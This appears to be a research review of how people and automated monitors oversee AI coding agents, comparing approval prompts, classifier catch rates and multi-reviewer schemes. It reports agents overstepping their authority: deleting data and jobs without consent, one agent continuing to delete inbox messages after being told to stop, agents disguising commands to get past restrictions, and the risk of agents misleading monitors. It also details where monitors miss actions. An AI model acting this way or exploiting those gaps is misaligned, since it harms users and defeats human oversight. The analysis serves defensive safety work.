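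Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without paying attention because they come too often. Many users avoid it by turning off some or all of the requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. (If those percentages are of users who wrote rules, not of all users, about a quarter of users have a rule this broad.) A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python".

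*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' trouble with users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

These settings reduce coverage. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, coverage could not exceed 75%, and a 13.6% catch rate would fall to about 10% overall. Some tools also learn from past approvals which actions to stop asking about. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because their 18 interviews and 115 survey responses suggest that such approvals may reflect fatigue.

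### Why people miss rare dangers

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

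Part of the explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner. They also need stronger evidence before they say yes, which a simple rule of probability makes sense of:

odds of danger after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence.

Suppose an odd feature is 20 times as likely to appear in a dangerous command as in a harmless one. If half of all commands are dangerous, the odds that a command with this feature is dangerous are 20 to 1, and anyone would refuse it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, the odds are about 1 to 50, and the command is probably fine. Approving whatever is probably fine works well for routine commands but badly for an irreversible deletion, where one wrong approval can do more harm than hundreds of needless refusals.

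Some misses may be hasty keypresses. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Giving reviewers a few seconds to cancel a command they have approved might therefore help, although nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

Attention also declines the longer people keep watch. In Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter later. Approving an agent's actions is less monotonous because users have other work to do, but that work competes for their attention.

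The closest parallel in daily practice is in medicine, where hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be unsafe. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 outpatient alerts, of which clinicians overrode about half, and judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate, like a 97% approval rate, can come from a mix of good judgment and habit.

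### Why code reviewers catch more

Rarity is one difference, since the code in the review experiments was full of planted bugs and few of an agent's commands are dangerous.

Yan's participants also decided much faster than the developers in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues. The developers spent five to seven minutes on a small change, while Yan's participants took 142 seconds over all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

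Unlike a diff, a command also often omits much of what a reviewer needs. For example, someone who approves a request to run a setup script authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts an uninformative prompt as a factor in 31 of its 290 reports.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the missing context matters. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks permission to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but only someone who knows where the file came from can see the problem. With a conventional prompt, participants caught 45% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68%.

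Finally, a code reviewer can usually choose when to start, whereas a permission prompt interrupts. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the interrupted person has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done, and how the next step might go wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent and interrupted it, and some developers may rely on this instead of prompts. Interrupting can work when an agent is drifting off course, but not when a deletion finishes before anyone reacts. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, despite an instruction to confirm first, and continued after she told it to stop.

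### Fewer prompts, better prompts and whole plans

If prompts wear people out, sending fewer of them should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every risky action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose a user sees 200 prompts in a session and catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 and 5% after that, for an average of 8%. Cutting the session to 50 prompts that still include every dangerous command would roughly double the catch rate, but the user would still miss about five in six.

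In a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants to review, including all seven that overreached. Participants blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. But bad actions were common in both groups, so the result is weak evidence of how well a developer would catch one in thousands.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked only 40% of all overreaching actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but letting people write the rules clearly didn't solve the problem.

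More evidence supports better prompts. Hossain and colleagues arranged the facts from their log around the outcome, with a sentence stating what the pending action would do given the earlier steps. Participants who saw this version caught 76% of unsafe requests. Most of the improvement over the conventional prompt came from the added information. Arranging that information added about eight more points, which could be due to chance.

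The detailed prompt worked better, but it raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered approval of harmless requests from 92% to 86%. At that speed, a developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on approvals. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them, which is a stronger reason to cut the number of prompts than fatigue alone.

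Reviewing a plan lets users make decisions while they still have the task in mind. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based supervision was associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but it did less to help people stop such an action once it was visible. A plan can't include a mistake the agent hasn't made yet, such as picking the wrong job on a cluster, so reviewing the plan doesn't replace checking the command itself.

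People can also check an agent's work at chosen points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, either at the end or at intermediate points that a model selected to save time. Tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time rather than the share of errors caught, and a check after several steps comes too late if one of them was irreversible.

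Users can't judge from their own confidence whether they are checking well, whatever the format. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty work when a test visibly failed. When nothing failed, they often missed the defect but remained highly confident, in some cases after running checks that couldn't have revealed it. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a display meant to help people let them locate an agent's errors faster, but also made them more confident when they were wrong. A trial of a new approval screen should therefore plant some dangerous actions and count how many people stop them, rather than ask users whether they feel in control, since Yan's participants reported high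 control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

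## How well automated monitors catch dangerous agent actions

Auto mode, the monitor in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its tester study. Two other tests of the same monitor gave catch rates of 83% and 19%, and the makers of rival monitors report rates of about 90%. These figures can all be accurate because the tests used different kinds of dangerous action. Knowing what a monitor receives, how it decides, and which actions never reach it helps explain the differences.

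### How auto mode decides

Auto mode uses fixed rules to allow reads and most project edits, and sends nearly everything else to its monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It first suspends the user's broadest permission rules, such as one that allows every Python command. According to Anthropic, these rules would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply.

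The classifier works from a long written prompt that requires it to judge commands by what they do, however they are worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess the script, and it must treat several commands chained together as one action. It must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't given permission to fix anything.

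The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging, and modifying jobs that the agent didn't create. A few exceptions allow actions such as installing packages that the project already lists. Organizations can edit these rules and name the servers and repositories they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in.

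The decision has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier gets the same prompt again with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic runs the second stage on only a small share of them.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

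Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% |

The filter alone would interrupt an agent's harmless work about once every twelve actions. Adding the reasoning stage reduces this to once every 250, but raises the number of missed overeager actions from 3 or 4 out of 52 to about 9.

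Misses increase because auto mode blocks an action only if both stages object. The catch rate is therefore a product:

catch rate of both stages = catch rate of the filter × share of its correct alarms that the reasoning stage upholds.

The filter flagged 93.4% of dangerous actions, and the reasoning stage kept 89% of those flags, so the two stages together caught 83%. The reasoning stage dismissed about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags. Improving the reasoning stage can't raise the catch rate above 93.4%, because that stage never receives the actions that the filter let through.

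A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent often finds a safer approach. A missed deletion can do far more, so a company whose agents work on critical systems might reasonably accept more false alarms than Anthropic did. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, as a later section explains.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully. In the tester study, people caught 13.6% of the planted commands, which suggests that few people review that carefully.

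### Danger identified, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that approval to cover the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

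Clearer instructions can prevent some of these actions before any monitor has to judge them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks, with and without a statement of what the user consented to. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. The increase was 12 to 17 percentage points on every underlying model compared. Users rarely write such statements, so a benchmark that includes them will make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use.

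For a few commands, Claude Code uses a fixed rule instead of judging whether the user consented. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, none of its modes automatically approves a recognized command to delete critical folders, and a user's allow rules can't override this. However, users who have already chosen to bypass permission checks can turn off the approval prompt. A fixed rule avoids errors in interpreting what the user said, but it works only for commands that the program recognizes.

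### What the monitor gets to read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent might mislead the classifier by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. A similar concern, discussed in section two, applies to code reviewers who read the author's notes before the code. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because an attacker would plant instructions there.

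When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages too, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a competing monitor and reports the opposite result for the agent's messages. Removing them made Apollo's monitor worse, while removing tool output reduced its accuracy only slightly. The two findings may be compatible, because Anthropic added both kinds of text together and the tool output could have caused the drop it found. Apollo also used different test cases, made by inserting failures into recorded sessions. An agent's messages might help expose an inserted failure, whereas an overeager agent's messages are more likely to justify its actions. A test on real overeager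 actions that varied only the agent's messages would help settle the question.

Without tool output, the classifier lacks some facts it needs. In the "cancel my job" case, it can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up, or who owns the job. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts directly, so that they don't depend on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, the classifier receives the current state of the repository. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. After changes of this kind, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although that rate doesn't measure how well auto mode catches accidents.

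Some accidents are easy to recognize by comparing the request with the action. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. In another case, auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of containers. It also blocked deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

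### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on confinement. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from section one, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while Auto-review interrupted the user three times.

Trębacz and colleagues have a separate agent decide whether to approve an action because the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

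The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% only approximates the false-positive rate, because users also approve dangerous commands, so some of the denials may have been right.

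The reviewer was GPT-5.4, set to use little reasoning. More powerful models were better at recognizing risk and working out what the user intended, so the catch rate will probably rise as OpenAI replaces the model. A better model won't catch harmful actions inside the sandbox, because those actions never reach the reviewer.

### A monitor that scores severity

Apollo's Watcher Live works with Claude Code and Codex. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions. A cheap model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger one, which makes the final decision. Both models score severity from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the score at which Watcher blocks an action (6 by default). In ordinary use, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, and it adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agent.

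Apollo tested the monitor by inserting failures of chosen kinds and severities into real coding sessions. The test set had 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. The default version caught 92.9% of failures rated 8 to 10 for severity, including all the 9s and 10s, and blocked none of the harmless actions, which were rated 1 to 3. A cheaper version caught 88.4% of the severe failures.

These figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where many accidents belong. Apollo's examples of severity 7 include overwriting a project's main branch and killing colleagues' jobs by restarting shared servers. These closely resemble the entries in Anthropic's incident log. The severe group, by contrast, includes hijacked and deceptive agents as well as accidents such as the destruction of production data. The 92.9% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary overeager actions. It is probably also somewhat high for severe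 failures, because Apollo sells the product and chose the models and thresholds that did best on its own tests.

### Monitoring after the fact

OpenAI also checks its employees' coding agents after they have acted. When OpenAI described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and tool outputs. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Among other things, it found agents disguising commands to get past restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI saw no sign that the agents had goals beyond the user's task, so these look like extreme cases of overeagerness.

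When no agent is waiting for an answer, a monitor can use the strongest model available and read the session more than once. It can also check what happened after each command. For example, the log might show that a search pattern matched forty branches, which may not have been clear from the command. However, a warning after 30 minutes can't undo the harm. It may come early enough for someone to restore a deleted file from a backup, but an email will already have arrived.

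Apollo divides the monitoring work by how quickly each problem must be caught. A security flaw in new code can wait for a check before the code is merged, and an agent's exaggerated report of its results can wait a few minutes, but a leak of private data has to be stopped as it happens.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a catch rate, because the count leaves out anything that both the monitor and the employees missed. Fagan's inspections had the same problem, since defects that nobody had found yet couldn't be counted.

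To compare auto mode with human approval in real use, Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The difference agrees with the tester study, but users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes, so people may have chosen it for riskier work. Both percentages are also presumably much higher than they would be across all sessions, because they cover only flagged ones.

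### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The lowest catch rate comes from the independent stress test described in section one, which Ji and colleagues published in April 2026. The agent received 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The purpose of each request was clear, but the exact targets often weren't. Some requests named a single job, while others only hinted that a few old items might need attention. A fixed policy determined which objects the agent could touch, based on details such as the ticket number and the owner. The agent was not allowed to touch other objects with similar names.

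Of the agent's 253 actions, 142 were unsafe.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The classifier received 91 of the 142 unsafe actions and blocked 27 of those. In terms of the relation from section one,

27/142 = 91/142 × 27/91, or 19% ≈ 64% × 30%.

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions overall, and its classifier missed 70.3% of those it received. Sending every unsafe action to the same classifier would have raised the overall catch rate from 19% to 30%. A perfect classifier that received only the original share of unsafe actions would have raised it to 64%.

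The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it received (22 of 69), slightly more than the 29.7% of unsafe actions it blocked, so overall a block did not indicate that an action was unauthorized. Results varied by task. For job cancellations, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones, which is useful but far from perfect. For service restarts, it stopped 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time.

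The classifier seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had authorized it. Auto mode caught 25% of unsafe actions on systems labeled high-risk and 12% on low-risk ones, but its false-positive rate was also higher on high-risk systems, at 35% compared with 9%. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. Some of that difference came from the mix of tasks, but a command that deletes one branch also looks routine and doesn't show that the branch belongs to a colleague.

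Auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with permission checks turned off.

Each request ran only once, with one model, in a simulated environment. A second model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labeling mistakes of that kind don't explain the result.

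### Why 19% and 90% can both be right

| Test | Harmful actions in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% |
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager cases | 90.3% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic failures of severity 8 to 10 | 92.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 unsafe actions, mostly from ambiguous requests | 19.0% |

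Part of the difference comes from coverage. The four higher figures include only cases that a monitor received, while the 19.0% also includes actions that never reached the monitor. The fairer figure to compare with those four is 29.7%, which is still far lower.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. A monitor can recognize a clearly dangerous command with little information about what the user wanted. In the stress test, the right target and the wrong one often differed only in part of a name. Vaguer requests didn't consistently lead to more misses, so the main difficulty may have been the similar targets, which a monitor can't tell apart without information about who owns them.

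The labels differ too. Anthropic's 52 actions are ones that somebody noticed and leave out subtler overreach, so the 83% catch rate is probably too high for overeager actions in general. Ji and colleagues counted every action outside their policy as unsafe, including some that a real user might not have minded.

Grading authorization and damage separately can make results easier to compare. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses one 1-to-10 score for how far the agent went beyond what the user authorized and another for the consequences of the unauthorized actions alone. Apollo's severity score combines the two, so two monitors could have the same catch rate even though one misses small oversteps and the other misses disasters.

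No single number in the table will predict how a monitor performs in a particular company. A catch rate near 90% is plausible for obviously destructive commands, but it could be much lower for cleanup work on shared systems, where the agent has to choose among similar objects with different owners. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the March and April tests, so the 83% and 19% figures may be out of date.

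### Models that review code

Auto mode leaves most edits to project files for later code review, and increasingly another model does that review as well.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that developers later confirmed. Half of the bugs were found during the original human review, and half only after the change was merged. The AI reviewers could explore the code but weren't told that the change contained a bug. A review counted as successful if one of its five top-ranked comments identified the known bug.

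The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

The researchers took half of the benchmark's bugs from human reviews, so the paper's figure of 50% for people alone reflects how the benchmark was built and isn't a human catch rate. The paper also says that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%, which is the human half plus 64.2% of the other half. This assumes that people would still find the same bugs with an AI review in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers reported, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save them time.

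The models had trouble with much the same things as human reviewers. They did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop. The private code can't have been in the models' training data, which may explain some of the rest. The models also rarely ran the code. They sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change, which supports Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's explanations away from its classifier.

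Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems detected about a third of known defects in 174 changes to Python projects. The two best systems detected 46% and 49% of severe defects. *CR-Bench-v2* tested older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave them the diff but less freedom to explore the project than the agents in the other study had. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That benchmark measures agreement with human comments, and as section two explained, most of what human reviewers find has no effect on what the program does.

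An automated reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. Its comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the product only by its comments would overestimate how well it finds defects.

More context doesn't always help. All eight models in *SWE-PRBench* did worse when given more material around the change, whereas Apollo found that its monitor nearly always improved when given more of the session. The best amount of context probably depends on the model and the task, so it has to be tested each time.

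### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the paper argues that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code to the team at lower cost. It considers human review of agent-written code the worst arrangement, because agents produce more code than people can read. Reviewers end up approving whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, so their approval provides no real assurance. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

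The argument about volume is strong, given how people behave when they have too many permission prompts. The evidence that agents find defects better than people is weaker. Monperrus cites the Microsoft paper on review comments, which doesn't measure how many defects reviewers catch. Another argument is that agents solve most of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported faults in real software, but those tasks start with a description of the fault, whereas a reviewer has to notice it. The results from Yang and colleagues are better evidence, especially the 64.2% of bugs that human reviewers had missed.

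Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are still needed, because even the best agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. People were also better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, though worse at finding severe bugs. Pereira and colleagues likewise recommend that agents assist reviewers but not decide what gets merged. Their result is less persuasive now because newer models outperform the ones they studied.

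Monperrus discusses two further objections. An agent may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, whereas an unsure colleague would usually say so. If the models that write and review the code come from the same family, they may also overlook the same mistakes. The proposed remedy is to use several different models, require them to agree, and train them to say when they don't know. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, using several agents improved results by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Results improved by up to 5.8%, at about 10% more cost, when a prompt encouraged a single agent to explore more.

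Some teams are already reducing human review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. Counting these tracks the problems review is meant to prevent, but it can miss faults that take months to appear. Teams can also require different amounts of human review for different parts of a codebase. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that specifies how many people must approve a change and where the model may approve one. A company could use this file to let the model approve documentation changes while still requiring two people to approve changes to payment code.

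## What a second reviewer adds

A company that requires two people to approve each change to its payment code spends extra reviewer time on every change. The benefit depends on how much the second reviewer catches and how often both reviewers miss the same problem.

### Two purposes

A two-person rule requires someone other than the author to approve a change before it takes effect. Amazon's release pipeline enforces this rule by blocking unreviewed commits. The rule gives a second person a chance to notice mistakes and prevents anyone from making a dangerous change alone.

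Some versions of the rule mainly serve the second purpose. The US standards agency NIST includes "dual authorization" in its catalog of security controls. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces the text, two authorized people must approve certain privileged commands. The guidance presents this as protection against insiders, without mentioning honest mistakes, and suggests rotating the approvers so they have less chance to collude.

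Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system that checks code and configuration before they run on the company's servers, and that limits what any employee can do alone. The limit applies whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account, or received access by mistake. Google's book on secure and reliable systems treats both code review and multi-party authorization, in which several people must approve an action, as forms of peer review.

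In an emergency, waiting for an approver under such rules can prolong an outage. The British bank Monzo (2023) reviews the code behind its routine infrastructure changes. For urgent changes that no automated process covers, it wants two engineers to raise their access rights together for a limited time.

A second approver who barely reads a change can still deter a colleague from doing something outrageous, since two people would have to explain it afterward. Catching an accident requires the approver to read closely enough to notice it.

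### How much two checks catch together

Suppose one check catches a share p1 of harmful actions, another catches a share p2, and either can stop an action. Harm gets through only if both miss. If their misses were unrelated, this would happen with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Usually, though, an action that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past the other. The correlation r measures how strongly the misses go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two checks miss exactly the same actions. The probability that both miss is

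(1 − p1)(1 − p2) + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

The second term comes from the definition of correlation. If each check is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the first check's score has a standard deviation of √(p1(1 − p1)) and the second's has a standard deviation of √(p2(1 − p2)). Multiplying r by both standard deviations gives the covariance, which is how much more often the two checks miss together than they would if they were independent.

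Anthropic measured that auto mode catches 83% of real overeager actions. Two independent checks with that catch rate would both miss 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%, and together they would catch 97%. If the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, the share that both miss rises by 0.5 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 7 percentage points, so the pair misses 10% and catches 90%. A moderate correlation therefore more than triples the number of harmful actions that get through.

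Letting either check stop an action also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 10% of harmless actions, the pair stops between 10% and 20% of them, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. Auto mode, by contrast, blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it.

### A person behind the monitor

In Anthropic's tester study, a person and a monitor judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so we can see how much the commands they stopped overlap. The company reported how many commands each stopped and how many only one of them stopped. The remaining counts can be worked out by subtraction.

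| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The monitor alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding the person raises this to 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

The combined catch rate was disappointing mostly because people caught so few commands. If their misses had been independent of the monitor's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, rather than the 6 they did stop, and the combined catch rate would still have been only 90.5%. People caught 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked and 5% of those that it allowed, so the commands that the monitor missed were also harder for people to catch.

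The two checks in this table are not close to independent, even though their correlation (r) is only about 0.09. When one check is much weaker than the other, r can't get near 1. Here it would have been only 0.14 if people had caught nothing that the monitor missed. Anyone who estimates r for a weak check and a strong one should therefore look at the four cells as well.

The table is a poor guide to what a careful reviewer would add. A reviewer who caught 60% of the harmful commands the monitor allowed, roughly the rate of Yan's participants, would bring the total caught to nearly 96%. But they would have to study every command the monitor approves, and almost all of those would be harmless.

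### Extra human reviewers

The most direct test of extra reviewers took place at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone-switch programmers. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections of the new code over 18 months. For each inspection, they randomly chose the number of teams (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four, not counting the author). They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

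Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines of code than one, but four reviewers found no more than two reviewers did. Two separate teams did no better than one team with the same total number of people. Requiring the code's author to fix the first team's findings before the second team started brought no clear benefit. With two-person teams, the median wait before the last meeting was 20 working days under this requirement, compared with 10 for the other arrangements.

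The result for single reviewers comes from only seven inspections. The researchers stopped testing single reviewers early because they were doing badly, and stopping at a low point tends to exaggerate a difference. The result for four reviewers comes from 13 inspections of very different pieces of code, so the researchers could have missed a modest advantage.

It is still odd that four reviewers didn't find more defects. Reviewers seldom found the same defects when they read alone, and each found as many on a larger team as on a smaller one, so four should have found about twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that the meeting caused the shortfall. Larger teams dismissed more of the issues their members had reported, possibly including real defects, and didn't discover more defects during the meeting. If that is right, a team that wants the benefit of extra reviewers should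 send every objection to the author and not let the group dismiss any.

*Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), a follow-up on the same data, found that the code, its author and the choice of reviewers explained much more of the variation in defects found than the number of reviewers or teams did. A team that already has two reviewers would probably gain more from choosing them better than from adding a third.

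Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In a small randomized trial in simulated emergency care (Douglass et al., 2018), pairs of nurses caught planted errors more often than single nurses did, but most pairs still missed a wrong dose.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program from the same specification, then ran every program on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

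The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) described how adding protection at nuclear sites can make things worse. Backups may share a weakness, each guard may rely on the others to be alert, and managers who feel protected may take more risks. All three could happen with approvals. A reviewer who knows that a monitor has passed an action has a reason to skim, and a developer who expects two reviews may test less.

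### Models that miss the same things

Using another language model as the second reviewer is cheap, but models tend to get the same things wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

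For monitors, it matters how often both are wrong on the same action. This 60% doesn't measure that, so it isn't the r in the formula. A monitor can only allow or block an action, so two monitors that both miss a harmful action have necessarily made the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. Across three sets of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.33 and 0.39. On one set, all nine models were wrong about 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

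A standard formula converts this correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

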